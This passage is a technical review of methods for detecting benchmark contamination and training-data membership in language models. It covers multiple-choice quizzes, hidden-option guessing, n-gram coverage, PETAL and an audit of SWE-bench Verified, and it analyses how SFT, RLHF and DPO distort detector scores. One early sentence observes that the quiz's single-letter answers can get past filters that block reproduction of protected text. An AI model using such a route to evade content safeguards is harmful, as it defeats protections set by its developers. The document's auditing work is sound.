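Recognizing a text is often easier than reciting it. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) uses this in a multiple-choice test. GPT-4 writes three versions of a benchmark item, replacing words with synonyms while keeping the meaning and sentence structure. The tested model then sees the original, the three versions and a "none of these" option, and has to choose the one that appears in the named split of the benchmark. Because the model answers with a single letter, the quiz can also get past filters that stop models from reproducing protected text.

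Language models tend to favor certain positions in a list, whatever the options contain. Golchin and Surdeanu therefore first gave each model a version of the quiz in which all four texts were rewrites. On 100 items from the training split of AG News, a set of news articles, GPT-4 chose A 29 times and "none of these" 71 times, and never chose B, C or D. They then put the originals in the positions that the model chose less often than chance. GPT-4 picked the original 88 times when it was in B, 80 times in C and 75 times in D.

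They take the highest of these, 88%, as the maximum estimate of contamination. The minimum estimate corrects for guessing:

minimum = (share correct − baseline share) / (1 − baseline share),

where the baseline is how often the model chose that position when it held a rewrite. For B the baseline was zero, so the minimum is also 88%. If a model picked the original 55% of the time in a position with a baseline of 16%, the minimum would be 0.39 / 0.84, or 46%.

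To test the quiz, Golchin and Surdeanu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets released after those models' training data ended. They then gave the models three samples of 100 items, in which all, half or none of the items came from the training set. When all 100 had leaked, the quiz detected between 70 and 87 of them. When none had, it flagged between 2 and 5. Guided completion never found more than one item on the same samples.

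The estimates for the half-leaked samples, 47% to 49%, are close to the true 50% partly because errors cancel out. For GPT-3.5 on one dataset, the published precision and recall imply that the quiz detected 35 of the 50 leaked items and wrongly flagged 13 of the 50 clean ones, for a total of 48. An auditor could therefore get a fair estimate for the split and still be wrong about many individual questions.

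On public datasets with unknown contamination, the quiz produced maximum estimates of 51% to 95% for GPT-4. The reliability of these estimates is uncertain because the controlled tests did not include GPT-4, which also wrote the rewrites and may be better at spotting them. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the quiz estimated GPT-4's contamination at about 56%, compared with the 25% OpenAI reported from its own search of the training data. Golchin and Surdeanu attribute the difference to contamination that OpenAI's string matching missed, but false positives could also explain it.

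Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, also got mostly poor results from DE-COP, a similar method that asks a model to choose between a passage and its paraphrases. Its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.85 on books with GPT-3.5 models, but close to chance on most other datasets. On instruction data used to fine-tune open chat models, it was 0.43 to 0.52. The researchers suspect that weaker models do not answer such questions reliably enough for the test to work.

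### Guessing a hidden answer option

Multiple-choice benchmarks allow a different completion test, which Deng and colleagues call TS-Guessing. The auditor hides one answer option and asks the model to supply it from the question and the remaining options. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes the usual setting, where the hidden option is wrong. A capable model can work out the right answer, but a specific wrong option is harder to guess because the question writer had many to choose from. The score is the share of hidden options that the model guesses correctly.

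Some wrong options are still easy to guess. If a question asks which planet is closest to the Sun and the visible options are Mercury, Venus and Mars, the missing one is probably Earth. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the model guesses correctly on questions it cannot have seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) measures this on newly generated questions about machine learning and finance, and runs the same test on three existing benchmarks. All three tested models guessed far more hidden options on the existing benchmarks, but they also guessed some on the new questions, which the paper attributes to patterns among the options.

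This comparison is useful but imperfect, because an automatic generator wrote the new questions. If the existing benchmarks follow more predictable patterns than the new ones, a model will guess more of their options without having seen them. The difference in guessing rates is good evidence of contamination only if the two sets of questions are equally easy to guess.

### Similar samples and shared phrases

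An auditor can also sample many answers to the same question. If the model reproduces a memorized solution, the samples should be nearly identical, without the variation in wording expected when it solves the problem afresh each time. CDD, which Dong and colleagues introduced in *Generalization or Memorization* (2024), measures how tightly the samples cluster by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It treats an unusually tight cluster as a sign of contamination.

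They report that CDD achieves average relative improvements of 22% to 30% over other detection methods. CDD doesn't need the exact wording of the benchmark's answer, so it could in principle detect a solution the model memorized from somewhere else. But it only works if uncontaminated answers vary. Golchin and Surdeanu object that it flags nearly every item on summarization and on tasks with short answers, such as classification. Chat models are also harder to test this way because fine-tuning can itself make samples more alike.

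N-gram coverage compares the samples with the benchmark item instead of with one another. Hallinan and colleagues give the model the first half of a text and ask it to reconstruct the rest, usually drawing 50 samples. For each sample, they calculate the share of the true remainder covered by runs of words that also occur in the sample, counting only runs of at least a minimum length. In the FarmMath example, with a minimum of three words, the general output shares only "How many jars are left" with the true remainder, so its coverage is 5/19, or 0.26. ROUGE-L gave the same output 0.58 because it also counted scattered single words.

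The auditor then combines the 50 values into one score. Hallinan and colleagues favor the maximum, because a model may reproduce a memorized text in only a few samples but is unlikely to reproduce a long stretch of an unseen text by accident. Detection improved as they drew more samples, and a temperature near 1 worked best. The method therefore suits chat models whose providers no longer allow a temperature of zero.

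On WikiMIA, coverage had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.65 for the LLaMA base models, slightly below Min-K%. On the data used to fine-tune TÜLU, a family of open chat models, coverage reached 0.72 to 0.85 and the loss test reached 0.77 to 0.92. These are some of the few results for chat models with published fine-tuning data, and they suggest that fine-tuning data are easier to detect than pretraining data. However, the non-members came from instruction datasets that the TÜLU developers had considered and left out, so members and non-members may differ in style or difficulty, as the old and new pages do in WikiMIA.

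Hallinan and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models. They concluded that newer ones were harder to attack and took this as a sign of better privacy protection, but their results are mixed. The table shows the AUROC of coverage on two datasets. In WikiMIA-24, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are different articles from after March 2024. In WikiMIA-2024 Hard, the members and non-members are versions of the same articles, the former from the end of 2016 and the latter edited in 2024 or later.

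| Model | WikiMIA-24 | WikiMIA-2024 Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The newer models look more secure only on the Hard set. On WikiMIA-24 they look much easier to attack, although the difference in dates and topics probably inflates those figures. The Hard set controls for topic, but its labels may be less reliable for newer models. GPT-4o's training data run to late 2023, so OpenAI may have trained it on several later versions of each article, some closer to the 2024 text than to the 2016 text. The falling scores on the Hard set could therefore reflect less reliable labels as much as any change in how the models memorize.

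### PETAL

PETAL (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*) tries to recover the missing token probabilities from text alone. It relies on the observation that when a model's chosen next word is close in meaning to the actual one, the model has usually given the actual word a fairly high probability. For example, if a text continues with "sofa", a model that writes "couch" probably considered "sofa" a strong candidate, while a model that writes "elephant" probably did not.

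The auditor first needs a surrogate, an open model that provides token probabilities. At each position in a text, the auditor records the probability the surrogate gives the actual token and measures how similar in meaning that token is to the one the surrogate chose. The auditor fits a straight line to these pairs to convert similarity into probability. The auditor then feeds the same kind of text to the closed model one position at a time, measures how similar each token it produces is to the actual token, and uses the line to estimate the actual token's probability. The auditor calculates an approximate perplexity from these estimates and flags the text if the perplexity is low.

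On WikiMIA with Pythia-6.9B, PETAL had an AUROC of 0.64, the same as real perplexity and slightly below Min-K%'s 0.66. At a 1% false-positive rate, PETAL identified 4.9% of members, compared with 8.8% for Min-K%. Earlier text-only attacks, which measure how much the output changes when the auditor alters the prompt, performed at chance.

PETAL approximates perplexity well, but perplexity itself does little better than guessing on matched texts. PETAL also needs the closed model to continue a text from an arbitrary point, which chat interfaces make difficult. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes In-Context Probing, a later method aimed at fine-tuned models. Like PETAL, the text-only version of In-Context Probing replaces log-likelihood with similarity in meaning.

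### Partial questions and Qwen2.5

Plain completion has produced much clearer results on some recent open models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They gave the base models the first part of each problem, without a chat template or the name of the benchmark, and counted how often the greedy output matched the rest exactly.

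Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of a problem exactly in 54.6% of cases when given the first 60%. Llama 3.1 8B, a base model of similar size from Meta, did so in 3.8%. With only the first 40%, the rates were 39.2% and 0.6%. Neither model completed any problem from the first 60% on a May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models.

Problems from the same competition in consecutive years give a closer comparison. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and none of the 30 from 2025. The sets are small, but their questions are similar in style, so a general ability to write competition problems is unlikely to explain the difference.

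These results also depend heavily on how much of each problem is hidden. When Wu and colleagues hid only the last 20%, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5% of the new LiveMathBench problems. Many questions end with a stock request to find the value of something, so a model may guess a short ending without having seen the problem. If it gives each of five missing words a probability of 0.7, it will guess them all about one time in six. If 20 words are missing and an uncontaminated model would give each a probability of 0.3, the chance of guessing them all is about 1 in 29 billion.

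A long exact completion of a passage that nobody could guess is strong evidence that the model was exposed to it, but it doesn't show which page or file the text came from. A competition problem may have been on the web for years before someone put it in a benchmark, so a model may be able to complete it even if the official split was never in the training mixture.

A failed completion is much weaker evidence that the text was absent from the training data. Golchin and Surdeanu trained models on 100 items, and guided completion found at most one of them in any of the models. At a success rate of 1% per item, their standard sample of ten would contain at least one match only about 10% of the time. A chat model may also paraphrase the text or refuse to recite it.

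Wu and colleagues' results for the newer Qwen3 models show how far scores on the same test can fall after fine-tuning. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the problems exactly, and the chat version, Qwen3-14B, completed 7.4%. The rates for the 8-billion-parameter models were 32.0% and 5.8%. On AMC, a set of 83 problems from another competition, the 14B base model completed 48.2% and its chat version none. An auditor who tested only the chat models would have had far less reason to suspect a leak, even though their base models had memorized many of the problems.

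Wu and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 on a different measure, the share of truncated problems for which the output contained the correct answer. They also tested prompts with and without the chat template. The table gives the percentages for MATH-500 with greedy decoding.

| Model | Chat template | Full problem | First 60% | First 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | no | 72.2 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
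| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | yes | 50.6 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | no | 83.6 | 31.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | yes | 82.2 | 24.4 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | no | 43.6 | 15.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | yes | 38.8 | 10.6 | 5.0 |

The chat version of Qwen solves more of the full problems than its base model but recovers fewer answers from truncated ones. When the models see only the first 40% of each problem, using the prompt template lowers the base model's score from 41.2% to 10.0%, but the chat version's only from 16.0% to 13.2%. The same model can therefore look heavily or mildly contaminated depending on the prompt format.

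Answer accuracy is also harder to interpret than exact completion. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy of 53.6% with the Llama base model's 2.4%. But that Llama model answers only 1.6% of the full problems without a template, so its low score is weak evidence about memorization. The chat version of Llama, which can answer in this format, gets 15.0% on the partial problems. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, since many competition answers are small whole numbers, and some may come from contamination in Llama.

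The leak may also explain why other researchers found that reinforcement learning with random rewards improved Qwen's results on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues repeated this with GRPO and found no reliable gain from random rewards on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. They conclude that the training had helped the model retrieve memorized answers. Part of the apparent gain, however, only brought the model's score with the template up to the level it had already reached without one. The generated problems are also an imperfect control, because arithmetic differs a lot from competition mathematics.

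### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The probing can also be adaptive. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 tasks that ask models to fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each task comes with a description of the bug. The benchmark's creators also hold the developers' original fix, known as the gold patch, and tests that the model does not see.

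OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to try different prompts, and it could also write the first words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each response revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

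OpenAI reports that all three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. It published one example for each model, and some of the examples are more convincing than others.

Gemini 3 Flash received only a task identifier and a request for the task's description and patch. It produced a close version of the description and the complete patch, with the correct file, line numbers and new code. Little in the prompt could have helped it guess these details, so the output is strong evidence of exposure.

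GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of the description, which said that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It returned the exact condition the developers had added, which also covers a missing password. A good programmer might have guessed much of this fix from the hint, but the class, the function and the password check make a pure guess less likely.

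Claude Opus 4.5 correctly named a file and function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But the benchmark's reference fix deletes those lines, so they were already in Astropy's public source code, and a model taking the benchmark would find them in the files it has to repair. The example shows that Anthropic trained the model on Astropy's code, or on text that quotes it, but not that the model had seen the benchmark task or its solution.

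OpenAI found another sign of contamination in its own model GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tasks were so hard partly because their hidden tests checked for details that the descriptions left out. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The model's reasoning included statements that the Django web framework may have added this parameter around version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behavior. The model could have learned about the parameter from Django's release notes, and knowing about it helped with the task whether or not the benchmark itself was in the training data.

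The questioner in the audit had advantages that most outsiders lack, mainly many attempts per task and access to the solution. These made the audit more likely to find memorized text, but they also created a serious risk that the questioner would reveal parts of the solution, so OpenAI needed the additional judge. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, so the audit shows that some tasks leaked into training data but not how much this raised scores.

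For comparison, OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it recommended as a replacement. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. This makes it less likely that the procedure extracts patches regardless of the model or task. Separately, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

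## How instruction tuning and RLHF change the probability of a text

Every stage of training changes the probabilities a model gives to text, including text that the stage never used. The trace left by membership in the training data is small, and an experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of its size. The researchers reran the last 50 billion tokens of training before chat fine-tuning for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the data and its order the same, except that they swapped in one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. They used the institute's own run, which did not include the swapped-in documents, for comparison.

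Among the 4,832 pairs that were new to the model and had one document inserted once, the inserted document's log-probability rose by 0.022 nats per token more than its partner's. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so a gain of 0.022 makes each token about 2% more probable. Over a 100-token benchmark item, the gain would total 2.2 nats. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.73 nats per token with 32 copies. Fine-tuning can easily shift a text's log-probability by more than a single exposure does, whether or not the text was in the training data.

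### SFT and the response-only loss

Developers usually compute the SFT loss on the response alone. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which introduced the first TÜLU models, writes the loss as

L = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) × m(token),

where m is 1 for the tokens the assistant should write and 0 for all others. A leaked benchmark item therefore leaves its trace mainly on the answer. The probability of the question changes only as a side effect, because the same parameters produce both.

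Scoring the whole item dilutes this trace. Suppose an item has an 80-token question and a 20-token answer, and SFT raises the log-probability of each answer token by 0.5 nats. The average log-probability per token then rises by 0.5 nats over the answer but by only 0.1 over the whole item. If both averages are normally distributed across comparable items with a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, the AUROC is 0.81 for the answer alone and 0.57 for the whole item.

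Min-K% can miss memorization in another way. With K = 20%, it averages the 20 least probable tokens of the same item. Suppose six of them come from the answer and have log-probabilities of −4. After SFT, these six are easy to predict, and six question tokens at −2.5 replace them in the average. The score rises by 6 × 1.5 / 20 = 0.45, but memorizing the answer more thoroughly cannot raise it further because the average no longer includes any answer tokens. An auditor who applied Min-K% to the answer alone would average its four least probable tokens, and might see a rise from −4 to −0.5.

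Some training methods include the prompt in the loss. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) trains on both the instruction and the response, leaving out only the template's markers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) weights the prompt and response separately, where the usual practice is equivalent to a weight of 0 on the prompt and 1 on the response. Training in either way may leave a trace on a benchmark's questions as well as its answers. An auditor who doesn't know the developer's recipe therefore can't tell whether a clean result on the question is evidence against contamination during SFT.

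Measuring the loss on an item's solution can detect contamination well when the training set is small. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on data that included 64 problems from MATH-500, then measured the loss on each problem's official solution. The AUROC rose from 0.491 before training to 0.661 after one pass through the data and 0.908 after two.

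These figures don't hold for SFT at full scale. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) fine-tuned an open OLMo 3 base model on 2.15 million examples and drew members and non-members from the same datasets. On the resulting model, Min-K% had AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.570 across four kinds of task. In smaller runs, its average AUROC was 0.80 with 10,000 training examples and 0.50 with 100,000. A benchmark item that appears once in a large SFT dataset may therefore be almost undetectable with Min-K%.

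### The same text inside a chat template

The markers in a chat template are part of the context for every token that follows. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) shows how strongly they affect output. With the template, fourteen models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Without the template, the same request also produced comparisons to mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows.

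The markers also change the probability of a fixed text. Suppose a 60-token word problem begins "Tomas keeps bees", and the model assigns "Tomas" a probability of 1 in 5,000 as the first word of a document. At the start of an assistant's reply, where the text usually answers a user's message, the probability might be 1 in a million. Even if every later token kept its probability, this drop of 5.3 nats would lower the average log-probability by 0.09 nats per token, about four times the effect of one exposure in the OLMo 2 experiment.

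If the auditor places the suspect texts and the reference set in the same position, much of this penalty cancels out. The rest depends on the wording, because a text that begins "To find the total" is a more natural reply than one that begins by describing a beekeeper.

Moving the text to the user's turn avoids the odd reply, but response-only loss doesn't directly train the probabilities there. They come from pretraining and change with everything the model learns afterward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer supplied by the user.

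### The effect of reward on log-probability

In RLHF, the developer trains the model to produce responses with a high reward while keeping it close to a reference model, usually the one that came out of SFT. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and r(x,y) the reward. The training objective is to maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average is over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the same responses. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes departures from the reference model.

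The best possible π has a simple form, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves in a few lines. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

−β × KL(π ‖ π*) + β × log Z(x).

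The last term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Taking logarithms gives the change in a response's log-probability:

log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = r(x,y)/β − log Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so RLHF changes their relative probability only through the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.5 changes the log of their probability ratio by 5 nats, which multiplies the ratio by about 148. For a 100-token response, this is more than twice the 2.2 nats that one exposure would add. RLHF can lower the log-probability of a terse official solution by that much relative to a friendlier explanation of the same steps, even if the model memorized the official solution.

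The formula has no term for membership, but membership can still affect the shift because it can change π_ref, on which Z(x) depends. Suppose the official solution to a problem has a reward of 0.2 and every other response has a reward of 0.7. A reference model that memorized the solution gives it a probability of 0.6, and an otherwise identical model that was not trained on it gives it 0.06. At the optimum with β = 0.1, these probabilities fall to 0.010 and 0.00043. Both models now rarely produce the official solution, but the gap between their log-probabilities for it has grown from 2.3 to 3.1 nats.

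If the official solution instead has the higher reward, 0.7 against 0.2, the probabilities become 0.996 and 0.905, and the gap shrinks to 0.1 nats. The text is now likely under both models, so its high probability no longer shows which one memorized it.

Actual training stops well short of the optimum and adjusts the model on a limited sample of responses, so the formula predicts the direction of a change in a response's probability better than its size. The formula also applies only to responses, so the objective doesn't determine the probability of a benchmark question submitted as bare text, which is not a response to any prompt.

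Dai and colleagues measured such a shift when they trained Qwen2-7B by reinforcement learning on the same kind of problems. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, not on the official solution's wording. After 20 training steps, the loss on the official solutions had risen by 0.56 nats for the problems used in training, and the rise for the held-out problems differed by less than 0.01 nats. The shift was about 25 times the single-exposure effect in OLMo 2, although the two figures come from different models and kinds of text.

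### DPO and likelihood displacement

DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It starts from the same optimum, rearranged to give the reward:

r(x,y) = β × log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x).

Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt cancels Z(x), so the developer can train directly on the preferences, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. The resulting loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected response, measured relative to the reference model. If the preferred response goes from a log-probability of −20 to −24 and the rejected one from −22 to −30, the gap widens from 2 to 6 and the loss falls, even though both responses become less probable.

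Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the preferred responses. They produced it even when training models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 during training, averaged over ten prompts. Some of the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

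Their analysis traces the effect to pairs of preferred and rejected responses with similar internal representations in the model. Two solutions to the same mathematics problem often share most of their steps, so benchmark solutions may be especially prone to the effect. If a developer used an official solution as the preferred response, DPO could leave it less probable than before. Training on the solution would then shift the loss test toward the conclusion that it was absent from the training data.

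Displacement also affects text outside the preference data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found large drops in the probability of both preferred and rejected responses to held-out test prompts. A low score after DPO is therefore no better evidence of membership than a high one.

The WildTrace results are compatible with this but don't establish it. After DPO, the AUROC on code was 0.451 for perplexity and 0.429 for the neighborhood score, so members tended to look slightly less like training data than non-members. Min-K%++ gave 0.543 on the same texts. With 250 members and 250 non-members, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.026, so deviations of this size are not surprising among the many combinations tested.

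Zhang and colleagues found SFT data somewhat easier to detect than data from DPO or reinforcement learning. On question answering, Min-K%++ scored 0.618 for SFT, 0.544 for DPO and 0.470 for reinforcement learning. They attribute the difference to the training objectives, since only SFT directly maximizes the likelihood of a given response.

### Lower entropy and altered calibration

Chat models tend to spread their probability over fewer continuations than base models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. A branching factor of 12 means as much uncertainty as an even choice among 12 tokens. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), alignment tuning typically divides the branching factor by two to five, and can reduce it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response.

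Other measures also show less varied output after tuning. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped answers with similar wording. The base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.3 groups per question, and the chat version averaged 3.6. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked models to choose a number and found lower entropy after instruction tuning in every pair of base and chat models it measured. The base model's choices did not reveal which number the chat model would favor, so an auditor may be unable to predict from the base model which outputs tuning will make more likely.

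Part of the drop in the branching factor may come from the prompt format, because *LLM Probability Concentration* applied chat templates to the aligned models. Its figures describe the chat model as people use it, and may overstate the change for an auditor who submits text without a template.

Lower entropy can make a benchmark item more or less probable. Suppose a base model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Squaring these and rescaling them to add up to 1, which is a simple model of sharpening, gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The log-probability of the token in the benchmark rises by 0.27 nats if it was the most likely of the three and falls by 0.64 nats if it was the least likely. Memorized text should contain more of the model's top choices, so sharpening could raise its probability, but it could also raise the probability of any predictable text that the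 model never saw.

Token-by-token comparisons show how often fine-tuning changes a model's preferences. *The Imitation Game* (2026) checked how the base model ranked each token in text written by fine-tuned models. After SFT, 78.9% of the tokens were the base model's first choice, and 5.5% ranked below its top three. GRPO caused smaller changes. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared full next-token distributions, also on text written by the model trained with reinforcement learning.

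Such comparisons can miss changes that would matter to an auditor. A token can stay in first place while its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.95, which adds almost 0.9 nats to its log-probability. The text also comes from the fine-tuned model, so it mostly contains wording that is likely under that model, whereas a benchmark's official solution may contain a lot of wording that fine-tuning made less likely.

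Calibration is a related property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had worsened GPT-4's calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites that report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF can worsen calibration even when accuracy improves. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the base model and the version with only SFT were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO.

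The difference is consistent with their training losses. The loss used in pretraining and SFT is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data, but DPO's loss doesn't reward such a match. Min-K% and the loss test treat probabilities as estimates of how often a token follows a given context, and a DPO model's probabilities are therefore harder to read that way.

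Newer measurements don't all agree. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions at every size tested. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, which makes it hard to separate the format's effect from the training's. Good calibration on answers wouldn't guarantee that a detector's threshold still holds, because such a model can still give unfamiliar wording a different probability than its base model did.

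### What these shifts do to a detector

Some shifts in a detector's scores are more harmful than others. Suppose the scores on the base model are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for non-members and 1 for members. The difference between the scores of a random member and a random non-member then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of non-members and 26% of members.

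If fine-tuning raises every score by 0.5, the ranking doesn't change and the AUROC stays at 0.76. But the old threshold now flags 12.6% of non-members. In a set of 1,000 texts with 100 members, false accusations rise from 45 to about 113.

If fine-tuning instead shifts each item's score by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 and independent of membership and the original score, the variance in each group doubles and the AUROC falls to Φ(1/2) = 0.69. A new reference set would restore the 5% false-positive rate, but not the lost separation between the groups. The table gives these cases and three others, all calculated from the same assumed distributions.

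| Change after fine-tuning | AUROC | FPR at old threshold | TPR at old threshold | TPR at a new 5% FPR threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 5.0% | 26% | 26% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.76 | 12.6% | 44% | 26% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.6% | 13% | 26% |
| Random shift for each item | 0.69 | 12.2% | 32% | 17% |
| Only members rise, by 0.5 | 0.86 | 5.0% | 44% | 44% |
| Only members fall, by 1 | 0.50 | 5.0% | 5% | 5% |

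The last two rows list shifts that correlate with membership. SFT on leaked answers can widen the gap, while high rewards for the official answer can close it, as in the example where both models came to favor the same solution. An auditor can't tell from the chat model's scores alone which of these shifts occurred.

The OLMo 2 experiment provides a check against real training. Banaei and colleagues put the model with the inserted documents and its twin through the official post-training, using identical data and settings. They scored the documents as raw text, without a chat template, and used the twin as the reference. In the table, the standardized effect is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

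| Stage | Average effect, nats per token | Standardized effect | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.0221 | 0.71 | 0.767 |
| After SFT | 0.0155 | 0.65 | 0.731 |
| After DPO | 0.0199 | 0.58 | 0.708 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 0.55 | 0.697 |

Post-training preserved 89% of the average effect, but the AUROC still fell. The spread between pairs, calculated by dividing the average effect by the standardized effect, grew from about 0.031 to 0.036 nats per token. SFT alone reduced the average effect by 30%, but it also reduced the spread to about 0.024, so detection worsened less than the smaller effect would suggest.

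Post-training also changed which documents carried the signal. A pair's effect before post-training had a correlation of 0.59 with its effect after SFT, but only 0.32 with its effect after reinforcement learning. The AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.745 for Stack Exchange posts, while it rose slightly for arXiv papers, from 0.718 to 0.737. These results resemble the random item-specific shift in the illustration, although they come from one small model and one recipe. The AUROCs are also higher than an outside auditor could expect, because the auditor would have no twin of the model under test.

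### Min-K% and Min-K%++ on a sharpened model

Min-K% is sensitive to item-specific shifts because it uses only the least probable tokens. Suppose a 50-token solution contains three formatting tokens that the base model predicts easily, with log-probabilities of −0.5, and RLHF lowers these to −8. With K = 20%, the score averages the ten least probable tokens. The three formatting tokens displace three tokens at −3, so Min-K% falls by 1.5, while the average over the whole solution falls by only 0.45. This can happen without any change in the model's memory of the solution.

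Min-K%++ compares each token with the mean and standard deviation of log-probability under the model's own distribution. Sharpening changes both. In the earlier example, the actual token had a probability of 0.2 at two positions. At one, eight alternatives had 0.1 each, and at the other, a single alternative had 0.8. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities gives these results:

| Position | Probability of actual token | Log-probability | Min-K%++ value |
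|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weaker alternatives | 0.20 → 0.33 | −1.61 → −1.10 | +2.00 → +1.41 |
| One stronger alternative | 0.20 → 0.06 | −1.61 → −2.83 | −2.00 → −4.00 |

At the first position, the same change raises the token's log-probability but lowers its Min-K%++ value, because the log-probability is now fewer standard deviations above the mean for the model's predicted distribution. At the second position, both measures fall, and the Min-K%++ value doubles in magnitude. A Min-K%++ threshold set on the base model can therefore fail even if sharpening affects members and non-members in the same way.

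Subtracting the mean also seems to be the part of Min-K%++ that helps. On the OLMo 2 model before post-training, Banaei and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.527 with Min-K% and 0.559 with Min-K%++. A simpler score that subtracts the mean at every position, without selecting tokens or dividing by the standard deviation, reached 0.566. The intervals overlap, so the ranking of the last two is uncertain.

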